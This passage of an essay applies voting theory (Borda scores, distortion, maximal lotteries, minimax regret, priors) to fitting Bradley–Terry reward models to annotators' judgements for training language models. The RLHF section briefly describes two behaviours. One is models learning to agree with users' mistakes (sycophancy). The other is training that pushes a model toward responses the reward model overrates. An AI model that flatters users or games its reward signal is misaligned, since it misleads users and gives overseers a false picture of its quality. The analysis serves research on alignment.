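and x has the higher average welfare. In a uniform electorate, every voter chooses y with probability 0.544. Each has a gap of ln(0.544/0.456) = +0.18, so y has the higher average welfare. The vote totals look the same in both cases.

As Halpern and colleagues noted, only a straight-line link between utility and choice would rule this out. To see why, let F(t) be the probability that a voter chooses the plan she prefers by a gap of t. Suppose a share w of voters prefer y by s, the rest prefer x by t, and the vote splits evenly, so that

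w(F(s) − ½) = (1 − w)(F(t) − ½)

The average gap is zero only if ws = (1 − w)t. Both equations hold only if (F(s) − ½)/s = (F(t) − ½)/t, which is true for every s and t only if F is a straight line. So if F is curved, one plan has a higher average in some evenly split electorate. Swapping the plans' names gives another evenly split electorate in which the other plan has the higher average.

The probability of choosing one alternative over another can rise in a straight line with the utility gap between them only if that gap is limited, because probabilities must stay between 0 and 1. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes an earlier model in which each voter's utilities add up to 1 and she votes for each alternative with probability equal to its utility. An alternative's vote count is then an unbiased estimate of its total utility. But a voter who values two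 plans at 0.9 and 0.1 would have to vote for the worse one a tenth of the time, and there is no particular reason to expect that.

### Using only what the ballots determine

The most modest response is to choose by a quantity that is the same for all observationally equivalent electorates, such as the Borda score. Many analysts do this without realising it when they fit a single Bradley–Terry model to voters who disagree, because the fitted utilities rank the alternatives by Borda score.

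To prove this, suppose the survey draws the two alternatives in each comparison independently, picking alternative j with probability dⱼ, and let P(i, j) be the share of voters who choose i over j. A comparison of an alternative with itself counts as half a win. Since the best fit matches each alternative's expected wins to its actual wins, unlimited ballots give, for every alternative i,

Σⱼ dⱼ P(i, j) = Σⱼ dⱼ / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ)))

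where the r's are the fitted utilities. The left side is the Borda score of i. The right side is f(rᵢ), where

f(t) = Σⱼ dⱼ / (1 + exp(−(t − rⱼ)))

This function is the same for every alternative and increases with t, so one alternative has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher fitted utility. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Zermelo's work in the 1920s.

The proof holds whether or not the Bradley–Terry model is true. The vote shares determine the fitted utilities up to a constant, so the parameters are identified, but in a mixed electorate the fitted utilities do not measure average welfare. In the example, the fitted utility gap between the two plans is +0.18 for both electorates.

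With three alternatives, the Borda winner can have the lowest average welfare. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives an example about summary length, with three equally common types of reader.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First type | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Second type | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Third type | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Share of comparisons won against the others | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

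The medium summary wins narrowly because it is the second choice of both groups with strong views. Whether this is a fault depends on what the group as a whole wants. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda's rule as favouring broad acceptability over deep support, which suits a group looking for a compromise, but critics say it rewards blandness.

A second weakness is that the Borda order depends on which comparisons the organiser asks for. *Direct Alignment* gives another example, with three alternatives and two equally common types of voter. One type assigns the alternatives utilities of 6, 1 and 4, and the other assigns them 3, 9 and 4. The second alternative has the highest average utility. It also has the highest Borda score when the survey draws the third alternative 2% of the time and the other two equally often. If the third alternative is drawn 4% of the time instead, the first alternative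 wins, even with infinitely many ballots.

The same paper tested how common this is, using 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. It estimated utilities for different groups of respondents and varied how often each answer would appear in comparisons. The Borda order could change for 306 questions, and the top answer for 136. These figures count every question that some change in the survey design would affect, so a typical change would affect fewer.

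Near-copies of an alternative cause similar trouble. Suppose 60% of a town prefers a library to a pool and 40% prefers the pool. Someone then proposes a second pool design that everybody likes slightly less than the first. If each voter gives an alternative one point for every alternative they rank below it, the library averages 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points per voter and the first pool averages 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4, so the first pool now wins even though nobody's opinion of it or the library has changed.

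A group that uses Borda scores should therefore fix the list of alternatives and the sampling plan before the vote. It can then explain its rule without making any claim about hidden utilities, but it has not tried to find out which alternative does the most good.

### Fitted models as voting rules

If the fitted utilities don't measure welfare, the group can still ask whether the fitting procedure treats votes sensibly. *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, 2020) studies this question for random utility models fitted by maximum likelihood. It mentions researchers who pooled many people's judgements about which kidney patients should receive a transplant first, fitted one Bradley–Terry model to them, and used the result to help set priorities. The model's usual justification assumes one decision maker with imprecise perceptions, so it does not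 cover judgements pooled from many people.

| Property | Requirement | Do the fitted models satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto efficiency | If a beats b, and has more wins and fewer losses than b against every other alternative, a must not rank below b | Yes |
| Monotonicity | An extra vote for a over b must not weaken a, or strengthen b, relative to any alternative | Yes |
| Pairwise majority consistency | If the majorities form a ranking, the model must return that ranking | No |
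| Separability | If two sets of ballots each put a above b, the combined set must do so too | No |

The results cover both the Bradley–Terry and the Thurstone model. Pareto efficiency is valuable when utilities are not identified because, if every voter prefers *a* to *b*, then *a* has the higher average welfare no matter how the voters' scales compare. In that case, a model fitted to enough comparisons of every pair will rank *a* above *b*. Monotonicity guarantees that a vote for *a* cannot hurt *a*.

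The Bradley–Terry model violates majority consistency in a small example. Voters prefer a to b by 3 to 2, a to c by 3 to 2, and b to c by 10 to 1. Alternative a beats both b and c, but the model gives utilities of 0 to a, 0.32 to b and −1.26 to c. It ranks b above a because b beats c by such a large margin. When Noothigattu and colleagues drew the three majorities at random, the Bradley–Terry model violated majority consistency in 16.6% of cases and the Thurstone model in 17.8%. The exact rate for Bradley–Terry is one sixth, by the Borda theorem. Real majorities are not uniformly distributed, so these rates are a poor guide to how often elections would be affected.

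For separability, suppose a beats c by 6 to 4 in each of two sets of ballots. In the first set, c also beats b by 100 to 1, and in the second, b beats a by 100 to 1. Either set alone puts a above c. The combined ballots strongly favour c over b and b over a, so the model puts c above a. Noothigattu and colleagues consider this behaviour perfectly sensible, which seems right if there is a true order to find. The problem also disappears in the Bradley–Terry model if voters compare every pair equally often, because the order then depends only on the number of wins, which add up across sets.

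A group that regards majority rule as binding should not use these models. For other groups, the two properties that hold are reassuring about fairness and responsiveness, but not about how much welfare the choice might lose.

### Limiting the worst ratio

The *distortion* of a rule is the highest possible ratio between the average welfare of the best alternative and that of the rule's choice. A rule with a distortion of 2 always obtains at least half the attainable welfare. Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced the idea in 2006, according to *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (2026).

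The early work assumed that voters rank alternatives without error, and its results were discouraging. If each voter's utilities add up to 1, the best possible distortion grows as m² for rules without a lottery and as √m for rules that may use one, as *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* (2026) reports. Borda's rule has no finite guarantee, while plurality, which counts only first choices, is close to the best rule without a lottery. Gölz and colleagues regard such prescriptions as unnatural.

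Better guarantees are possible if we assume that voters make mistakes. Each voter has utilities between 0 and 1 and follows the Bradley–Terry model with a noise scale of 1/β. A voter chooses an alternative with utility 1 over one with utility 0 with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−β)), so β is the log-odds of choosing correctly when the utilities differ as much as possible. If p is 99%, β is ln 99, or about 4.60. Mistakes help because voters make more of them when they care less about the choice, so vote shares contain some information about how strongly voters care. As β grows, this information disappears and the guarantees become worthless.

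*Maximal lotteries* offer the best guarantee. This rule assigns probabilities to the alternatives so that no rival would win more than half the votes, on average, against an alternative drawn from the lottery. An alternative that beats every other by a majority is chosen with certainty. In Condorcet's example of a cycle, a beat b by 6 votes, b beat c by 24, and c beat a by 10. Each alternative's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, which gives 24/40 = 60% for a, 25% for b and 15% for c. Kemeny's and Borda's rules both pick b.

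The proof of the guarantee rests on two straight lines. The logistic curve is steepest at a gap of zero, where its slope is β/4, and between gaps of 0 and 1 it lies above the line that joins its endpoints, whose slope is p − ½. It follows that a voter with utilities u and v for two alternatives chooses the first with probability at most

½ + (β/4)u − (p − ½)v

Now compare the lottery with the best alternative. The lottery wins at least half the time, so averaging over voters gives

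0 ≤ (β/4) × welfare of the lottery − (p − ½) × welfare of the best alternative

and the ratio of the two welfares is at most β/(4p − 2).

For Borda's rule, Gölz and colleagues have to apply the two lines twice, so their bound is the square of this ratio. Alipour and Goyal prove that twice the ratio is also a bound, which is smaller once β exceeds about 3.8. The table gives the smaller of the two.

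| Chance of choosing an alternative worth 1 over one worth 0 | β | Bound for maximal lotteries | Bound for Borda's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.21 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.37 | 1.89 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.34 | 4.69 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 3.46 | 6.92 |

Gölz and colleagues show that, for large β, Borda's distortion is about β, roughly twice that of maximal lotteries. Plurality's distortion is much higher. Alipour and Goyal prove that it grows at least in proportion to the smaller of e^β and the number of alternatives. These results reverse the early theory's ranking of the rules.

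No rule can beat maximal lotteries in the worst case if each voter answers only one question. Gölz and colleagues prove this with different electorates that produce the same ballots. Suppose β = 4.60 and 2.3% of voters value alternative a at 1 and everything else at 0, while the others value a at 0 and everything else at 0.01. Average welfare is 0.023 for a and 0.0098 for each of the rest, a ratio of 2.34. But every pairwise vote splits evenly, so the special alternative can't be identified from the ballots, and when there are many alternatives, a rule will almost never pick it. The exact ties are contrived, but the preferences are not so strange. A wheelchair ramp, for example, may matter enormously to a few residents and hardly at all to anyone else.

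A guarantee that covers all possible elections can be too loose for a particular one. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* studies how to find the best possible distortion for a given set of ballots. In the example with two plans and β = 4.60, choosing y on 54.4% of the vote can lose at most a factor of 1.61. The loss from choosing x has no finite limit, because the 54.4% might come from 9% of voters who love y and 91% who get nothing from either plan.

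There are several objections to using distortion as a guide. A council may find it hard to defend a lottery to the losing side, but avoiding lotteries can increase distortion. For large β, Alipour and Goyal show that any deterministic rule based on rounded pairwise margins has a distortion of at least about 5β/8, compared with β/2 for maximal lotteries. Using the same scale from 0 to 1 and the same β for everyone also assumes a way of comparing people, as the common noise scale discussed earlier does. If some voters have stronger feelings than the scale allows, the guarantee does not cover them.

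The ratio also depends on the zero of utility, which cannot be inferred from ballots. Suppose in the divided electorate the larger bloc values y at 0.48 and x at 0, and the smaller bloc values y at 0 and x at 1. The average utility is 0.29 for y and 0.40 for x, so choosing y loses a factor of 1.39. If the larger bloc instead values y at 1 and x at 0.52, the ballots are the same, but the averages are 0.60 for y and 0.71 for x, and the factor is 1.19. The difference between the averages is 0.11 in both cases.

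### Minimising maximum regret

A group can avoid the arbitrary zero by comparing differences in welfare. The *regret* of a decision is the average welfare the group loses by not choosing the best alternative. The *minimax regret* rule picks the decision whose largest possible regret is smallest.

The rule needs a limit on how strongly voters can feel, because otherwise the possible regret is infinite for both plans. Suppose the group assumes that nobody's choice is more than 99% certain. The average gap in favour of y could then be as low as −0.57, if 36% of voters choose y with probability 0.01 and 64% choose it with probability 0.84. It could be as high as +1.23. The largest possible regret is therefore 0.57 for y and 1.23 for x, so the rule picks y.

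| Most certain choice that any voter makes | Possible average gap with 54.4% of votes for y | Vote share at which y is certain to have the higher average |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.05 to +0.39 | 53.4% |
| 99% | −0.57 to +1.23 | 62.0% |
| 99.9% | −1.41 to +2.30 | 68.3% |

The last column shows that an assumption about the strength of feeling can identify the decision. If the group assumes that no choice is more than 99% certain, a plan with 62% of the vote has the higher average welfare whatever the blocs look like. But the result is quite sensitive to this assumption, which the group cannot check against anonymous totals.

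With two plans and the same limit on both sides, minimax regret agrees with the majority whatever the limit is. This changes if the group can mix the plans. Choosing y with probability 68% and x with probability 32% reduces the largest expected regret from 0.57 to 0.39. A town could get the same protection without a lottery by adopting y in 68% of its districts and x in the rest, provided the benefits are proportional and the districts have similar residents. The economist Charles Manski has long argued for this kind of diversification when planners only partly know a policy's effects.

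Minimax regret, like distortion, gives full weight to the electorates at the ends of the range, however unlikely they are. Adding a third plan to the list can also reverse the choice between x and y, because the new plan changes how much the group could lose by choosing each of the others. A group should therefore settle the list before using the rule.

### Adding a prior

The group may have reason to think that some electorates are more likely than others. If it gives the divided electorate a prior probability of π and the uniform one 1 − π, the expected gap in favour of y is

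−0.52π + 0.18(1 − π)

which is negative when π is above about 25%. A group that considers the two equally likely should therefore choose x, the minority's plan. On two alternatives, Borda's rule, maximal lotteries and minimax regret without mixing all choose y, so the prior is the only one of these responses that can side with an intense minority.

Anonymous votes cannot change the prior odds between the divided electorate and the uniform one. Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by the ratio of the two likelihoods, which is always 1 because any set of anonymous votes has the same probability under both electorates. Votes can still rule out other possibilities. Suppose the group starts with equal probabilities for the divided electorate, the uniform one, and a third in which everyone chooses y with probability 0.6. If y wins 54.4% of 10,000 votes, the third electorate is practically impossible,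 and the other two end up with probability one half each. The same is true of a prior spread over many electorates. The votes determine the overall share, but the relative probabilities of electorates with that share stay as they were in the prior.

A prior can contain useful information. The council may have ratings from an earlier survey, or know from a similar dispute that one side cared much more. Ignoring this knowledge to stay neutral would waste it, and no way of reading average welfare from a fitted model is neutral anyway. An analyst who reports the fitted gap of 0.18 as the average gap is in effect assigning probability 1 to the uniform electorate.

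Whoever chooses the prior can choose the winner, and a large number of ballots makes the result look better supported than it is. The analyst can reduce this danger by reporting the prior at which the decision changes. For example, the report could say that x is the better choice if there is more than a one-in-four chance that the town is divided, and council members could then debate that probability. When there are many possible electorates, a single threshold is not enough, but the analyst can show the decision under several priors that different members find reasonable.

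### Are worst-case rules too cautious?

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* argues that universal guarantees can be too optimistic when conditions change or people act strategically, and too pessimistic because they rule out methods that work well on realistic data. Two rules with bounds of 2.34 and 4.69 may perform equally well in every election a town holds.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) provides some evidence from 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. The researchers treated the ratings as utilities, generated one noiseless comparison per person, and tested different methods on held-out ratings. They calculated distortion separately for six overlapping groups, such as people of a certain age or level of expertise. The theoretical bound on distortion is infinite without noise, but distortion in the worst-served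 group averaged 1.28 for a version of maximal lotteries that had to stay fairly close to equal probabilities.

This partly supports the charge of excessive caution. The requirement to stay close to equal probabilities limits how badly any method can do, and a choice between four coffees usually matters less than a choice between public services. The experiment also assumes that different people's ratings are comparable. The equal lottery, which ignores the votes, had a distortion of only 1.12 in its worst-served group. Maximal lotteries raised the average welfare of the whole population above that of the equal lottery but lowered it for several groups, so a good guarantee for the whole electorate did not protect every group within it.

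Brodkey and colleagues also prove that the loss is small when voters nearly agree. Let D be the gap in average welfare between giving every voter her own favourite and making the best common choice. With plenty of ballots, maximal lotteries lose at most (β/(4p − 2) − 1) × D. If β is 4.60 and D is 0.02 on the scale from 0 to 1, this is at most 0.027. The divided electorate has a D of 0.29 if the larger bloc values y at 0.48 and x at 0, and the bound is then nearly all the attainable welfare. Caution is therefore most justified when a group has independent reasons to suspect a deep division. The group cannot work out D from anonymous totals either, so it has to judge from other evidence whether its decision is more like choosing between coffees or deciding whether to build the ramp.

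## A case: human judgements used to train language models

Developers of language models ask many people to compare responses, fit a Bradley–Terry model to the answers, and train the language model to produce responses that the fitted model scores highly. This is a collective decision based on a parametric model, so, like the town, the developers must decide what to learn, which conventions are harmless, what disagreement means and which comparisons to collect.

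### From comparisons to behaviour

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Raheja and Pochhi (2026) divide into three stages in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*. The developer first trains a language model to imitate good examples. Annotators then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the developer fits a *reward model* to their comparisons, which gives each response a score that serves as its utility. Finally, the developer trains the language model to produce responses with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, skips the reward model but uses the same Bradley–Terry formula.

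The developer makes the collective decision when fitting the scores. Annotators may disagree about whether a blunt answer is better than a tactful one, but each answer gets only one score, and the last stage applies the resulting order to every user. Some developers make part of the decision before fitting. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems first replace conflicting labels with the majority's choice. The fitted scores then follow Copeland's rule, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win, instead of Borda's. A 6–4 vote counts as much as a 10–0 vote, and the developer loses the evidence of disagreement.

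### Why small errors grow

If the last stage works perfectly, the trained model gives response y with probability proportional to

(original probability of y) × exp(λ × score of y)

where λ is larger when the penalty is weaker. Adding a constant to the scores of all responses to one prompt has no effect, because it multiplies every term by the same number. The zero is therefore a harmless convention.

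The unit matters more, because doubling every score has the same effect as doubling λ. A developer who tunes λ by trial and error can correct for a unit that is the same for all prompts. But the unit may vary between prompts, because the Bradley–Terry model measures utility gaps relative to the noise in people's answers, and annotators may be more consistent about arithmetic than about poetry. Training then gives the most weight to prompts on which annotators are most consistent, which may not be the ones users care about most.

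The formula also explains why strong optimisation magnifies errors. Suppose the original model is equally likely to correct a user's mistake or to go along with it. The correction is better by 0.1 on average, but the reward model scores it 0.1 lower. In a Bradley–Terry model, these gaps correspond to the correction winning 52.5% and 47.5% of comparisons, respectively.

| λ | Corrections with the right scores | Corrections with the fitted scores |
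|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| 10 | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| 50 | 99.3% | 0.7% |

When many responses are possible, training also steers the language model towards those that the reward model overrates. Raheja and Pochhi describe the usual pattern, in which the reward model's score keeps rising as the language model moves away from the original, while the true quality of the responses rises and then falls.

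One concern is that models go along with users' mistakes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites evidence that annotators tend to prefer responses that match a user's views. It also summarises an explanation from *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) of how training strengthens models' tendency to agree with users. If the covariance between agreeing with the user and getting a high score is positive across the original model's responses, agreement becomes more common as λ rises from zero.

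### What an even split means

Annotators may split evenly because they answered at random, because they have a lasting difference of opinion, or because they have no preference. A developer needs to know which explanation is right before averaging their answers, since each calls for a different action.

Saravanan and colleagues describe each question with three numbers, μ, τ and α. They score an answer as +1 if the annotator prefers the first response, −1 if she prefers the second, and 0 if she has no preference. Let m be the average answer an annotator would give if she answered the same question many times. The mean of m over all annotators is μ, the variance of m between annotators is τ, and the share of answers that are 0 is α. The variance τ measures lasting disagreement, because random variation in one person's answers does not affect her m.

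A forced choice turns each 0 into a coin toss, so the first response wins a share (1 + μ)/2 of the votes. The votes determine μ but not τ or α, which can take any non-negative values that satisfy

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

After a 70–30 vote, for example, μ is 0.4. The share with no preference could be anything from 0 to 60%, and τ could be anything from 0 to 0.84 if everyone has a preference.

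Asking the same person twice determines τ. If her answers are Y₁ and Y₂, then

τ = Cov(Y₁, Y₂) = E[Y₁Y₂] − μ²

This holds because one person's two answers are independent draws with mean m, so their product has mean m². Averaging m² over annotators and subtracting μ² gives the variance of m. Suppose the vote splits evenly, so μ is 0, and annotators repeat their first answer 80% of the time. The product is +1 in 80% of cases and −1 in 20%, so τ is 0.6. τ is also twice the difference between how often two annotators disagree with each other and how often one annotator's two answers differ. In this example, those rates are 50% and 20%, which again gives 0.6.

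The developer cannot distinguish random answering from a lack of preference by repeating questions, because an annotator with no preference chooses at random each time. Letting annotators abstain solves this, since the share who abstain is α. But the developer cannot distinguish random answering from a lasting division using abstentions alone, so both repeated questions and an option to abstain are needed.

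| | Random answers | Two firm camps | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 50–50 | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| Annotators who repeat their answer | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Annotators who abstain if allowed | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Suitable action | Average | Personalise | Ask more |

Annotators with no preference may not choose as if by a fair coin toss. Suppose 30% of annotators prefer the first response, 30% prefer the second, and 40% have no preference. If three quarters of the last group pick the first response because it is longer, it wins 60–40 even though opinion is evenly divided. A developer who does not know about this bias can't even determine μ. Showing the responses in random order would not remove the bias.

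In the simulation mentioned earlier, Saravanan and colleagues used 360 questions, 120 for each action. The table gives the true values.

| Right action | τ | α |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Personalise | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Ask more | 0.02 | 0.35 |

Each question had 512 anonymous answers, between 2 and 64 pairs of repeated answers, and the same number of answers with abstention allowed. The full rule used all three kinds of answer. Its action was to ask more if the estimated α exceeded 0.15, to personalise if only the estimated τ did, and to average otherwise. It was the only rule that recovered all three actions. A rule that used only the anonymous answers always averaged, so it was right on 120 questions. A rule that added only repeats never chose to ask more, and one that added only abstention never chose to personalise, so neither could be right on more than 240.

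Even the combination needs a lot of data. With 64 repeated pairs, the standard error of τ can be about 0.13, and the true values were only 0.13 and 0.20 from the threshold. The paper's theorem guarantees a 95% chance of getting all 360 questions right with about 20,000 repeated pairs, 81,000 anonymous answers and 1,300 answers with abstention per question. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but a developer would probably still collect repeated pairs only for questions where the choice of action matters.

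The covariance formula also assumes that the second answer does not depend on the first, except through the person's views. If annotators remember their first answers and try to be consistent, random answering will look like a lasting division. Leaving time between the two questions should help. A lasting division may also come from annotators reading the instructions differently rather than from different values, in which case clearer instructions would be better than personalised responses.

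### Learning the average reward

Sometimes the developer finds that people's preferences remain divided but has to release one model for everybody. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali and colleagues argue that the target should then be the average reward, or average welfare. They reason that people's choices do not reveal the zero point of their utilities, so the decision should not depend on it.

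Suppose Ann values responses x and y at 1 and 4, and Ben values them at 4 and 2. A developer who wants to make the worse-off person as well off as possible picks y, because the lower value is 2 for y and 1 for x. Adding 5 to both of Ann's values does not change her choices, but the lower value is now 4 for x and still 2 for y, so the developer picks x. The average favours y both times. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of people's utilities avoids this dependence on where each person's zero is set. The result can still depend on the unit used for each person's utilities, and their model assumes the same noise scale for everyone.

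They also prove that anonymous comparisons can't reveal which response has the highest average reward, as the earlier example of the divided and uniform electorates illustrated. An ordinary reward model instead ranks responses by Borda score.

Their first remedy requires two labels from each annotator. Let g be the average utility gap between two responses, V the variance of this gap between people, and F the logistic function. An ordinary fit treats the vote share as F(g). A better approximation is

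vote share ≈ F(g) + ½F″(g)V

Shirali and colleagues prove that most practical estimation methods cannot recover V from anonymous data. With two labels per person, the developer can estimate the variance between people in the probability of choosing a response, and divide it by F′(g)² to approximate V. This variance is τ/4, so the developer can calculate the correction from the same repeated questions that reveal lasting disagreement.

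In a simulation with 40 possible responses and three equally common types of user, ordinary training favoured compromise responses, although responses closer to what the two outer types wanted had a higher average reward. The corrected method found these higher-reward responses.

However, the approximation is poor when opinions differ widely. In the divided electorate, V is about 11, and the formula gives y 70% of the vote instead of 54.4%. When V is below 4, the correction cannot change which of two responses wins, because the formula gives a share above one half exactly when g is positive. The correction accounts for how much people differ but not for whether the minority feels more strongly than the majority.

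The second remedy is exact but wasteful. The developer shows each pair of responses to a panel with one member of every user type, and keeps only the unanimous verdicts. If a member's utility gap is gᵤ, her odds of choosing y over x are exp(gᵤ). With n members, the odds that a unanimous panel chose y are the product of their individual odds:

exp(g₁) × … × exp(gₙ) = exp(n × average gap)

The divided electorate corresponds to a panel of five in which three members choose y with probability 0.9 and two choose it with probability 0.01. All five choose y with probability 0.9³ × 0.01² = 0.000073, and all choose x with probability 0.1³ × 0.99² = 0.00098. The logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second is −2.60. Dividing by 5 gives −0.52, the correct average gap, but only about one panel in 950 is unanimous.

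Shirali and colleagues prove that methods that train the language model directly on the panels' verdicts cannot avoid this waste when there are more than three types. Any such method that converges to the right answer must ignore every panel whose members disagree. The developer can use all the data by fitting a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores, but this requires training and storing several models. Both approaches require the developer to know which types exist and who belongs to each.

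The researchers tested the panel method on Llama 3, an 8-billion-parameter language model, using three simulated types of voter who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The reward model agreed with the true average reward in 93.9% of test cases, compared with 89.6% when it learned from anonymous labels. With direct preference optimisation, the figures were 71.7% and 67.4%. The comparison favours the panel method because each of its labels took at least three votes instead of one. The researchers redrew the three votes on each pair until all three agreed.

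### Overruling a unanimous preference

A language model can produce far more responses than annotators can compare, so the reward model calculates each response's score from its features. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of those features, and the developer fits the weights. As noted earlier, such a model can rank one response below another even when every annotator prefers the first, a problem unrelated to identifiability.

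Suppose annotators compare three pairs of responses that differ in detail and warmth, with the same number of votes on each pair.

| Pair | Extra detail in the second response | Extra warmth in the second response | Votes for the second response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 75% |
| 3 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 100% |

These votes could have come from two types of annotator who make no errors. Three quarters of the annotators give detail a weight of 1 and warmth 3, while the rest give detail −3 and warmth −1. Both types prefer the second response in pair 3.

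The best-fitting Bradley–Terry weights are 0.84 for detail and 0.62 for warmth. With these weights, the second response in pair 3, the unanimous favourite, scores lower than the first by 0.1 × (0.84 − 0.62), or about 0.02. This happens because the first two pairs mostly determine the weights. A one-unit difference in detail produced the same 75% majority as a two-unit difference in warmth, so the model gives each unit of warmth less weight. Getting pair 3 wrong worsens the fit only slightly, because its responses are so similar that any moderate weights predict a nearly even split.

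The votes determine these weights uniquely, and more votes in the same proportions would give the same result. Everyone prefers the second response in pair 3, and weights of 1 and 3 would preserve that preference. The error therefore comes from restricting the scores to a weighted sum and from how the fit trades off one comparison against another. A test for uniqueness would not detect this error, so the developer should count how many unanimous preferences the fitted model reverses.

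Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, prove that this failure can occur with the Bradley–Terry model and a broad class of similar methods, even if every annotator ranks every response. They propose a rule that fills the ranking from the top. Each place goes to the response that wins the most majority contests, among those that some set of weights could put there without reversing a unanimous preference. The rule requires that at least one set of weights respects every unanimous preference, which Ge and colleagues guarantee by assuming that each annotator's ranking comes from a weighted sum of the features.

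Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that the problem can still occur with more flexible reward models, where the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree or comes from a small neural network with one hidden layer. They propose changing the comparisons instead. If the differences in features point in every direction equally often and all have the same length, a fitted weighted sum respects every unanimous preference. In the example, reducing the warmth gap in pair 2 from two units to one changes the weights to 0.85 and 1.38, which puts pair 3 in the right order. Real responses may not cover every direction so evenly, and even in this ideal case the model can contradict a majority.

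The failure may matter little with large groups of annotators, who are seldom unanimous. Hollender and Kraiczy consider it more relevant when a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, replace the voters. One response can easily be worse than another on every principle, and the reward model should not then give it the higher score.

Richer features also cannot remove disagreement. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) divides the reward model's prediction error into two parts: differences between responses that the features miss, and preferences that no single score can fit, such as majority cycles. Richer features reduce the first part but can increase the second by revealing such cycles. In experiments, the total error was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. This probably reflects limits on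 training or data, because a model with extra features could ignore them and do at least as well as before.

Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, leave the comparisons unchanged and add a separate correction to each response's score. They keep the total correction as small as possible while making the scores agree with every unanimous preference, and with every majority preference except those they drop to break cycles. But a new response has no correction, so the developer must score it with the weighted sum alone. A second version of the method therefore also penalises the weighted sum's errors on the comparisons.

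They tested both versions on data from deliberation exercises in which groups of five people each ranked four statements written by a language model. Each trial combined 500 groups and used 768 features. The table shows how often the uncorrected weighted sum reversed a preference.

| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% |
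| Smallest corrections | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| Corrections with the penalty | 0.44% | 1.72% |

The figures for unanimous preferences are more informative, because a Bradley–Terry model takes the size of majorities into account and is not meant to follow every majority. Nasipuri and colleagues counted reversals among the same preferences they used to fit the weights. A method with 768 adjustable weights may do well on those preferences and still overrule a unanimous preference between two new responses.
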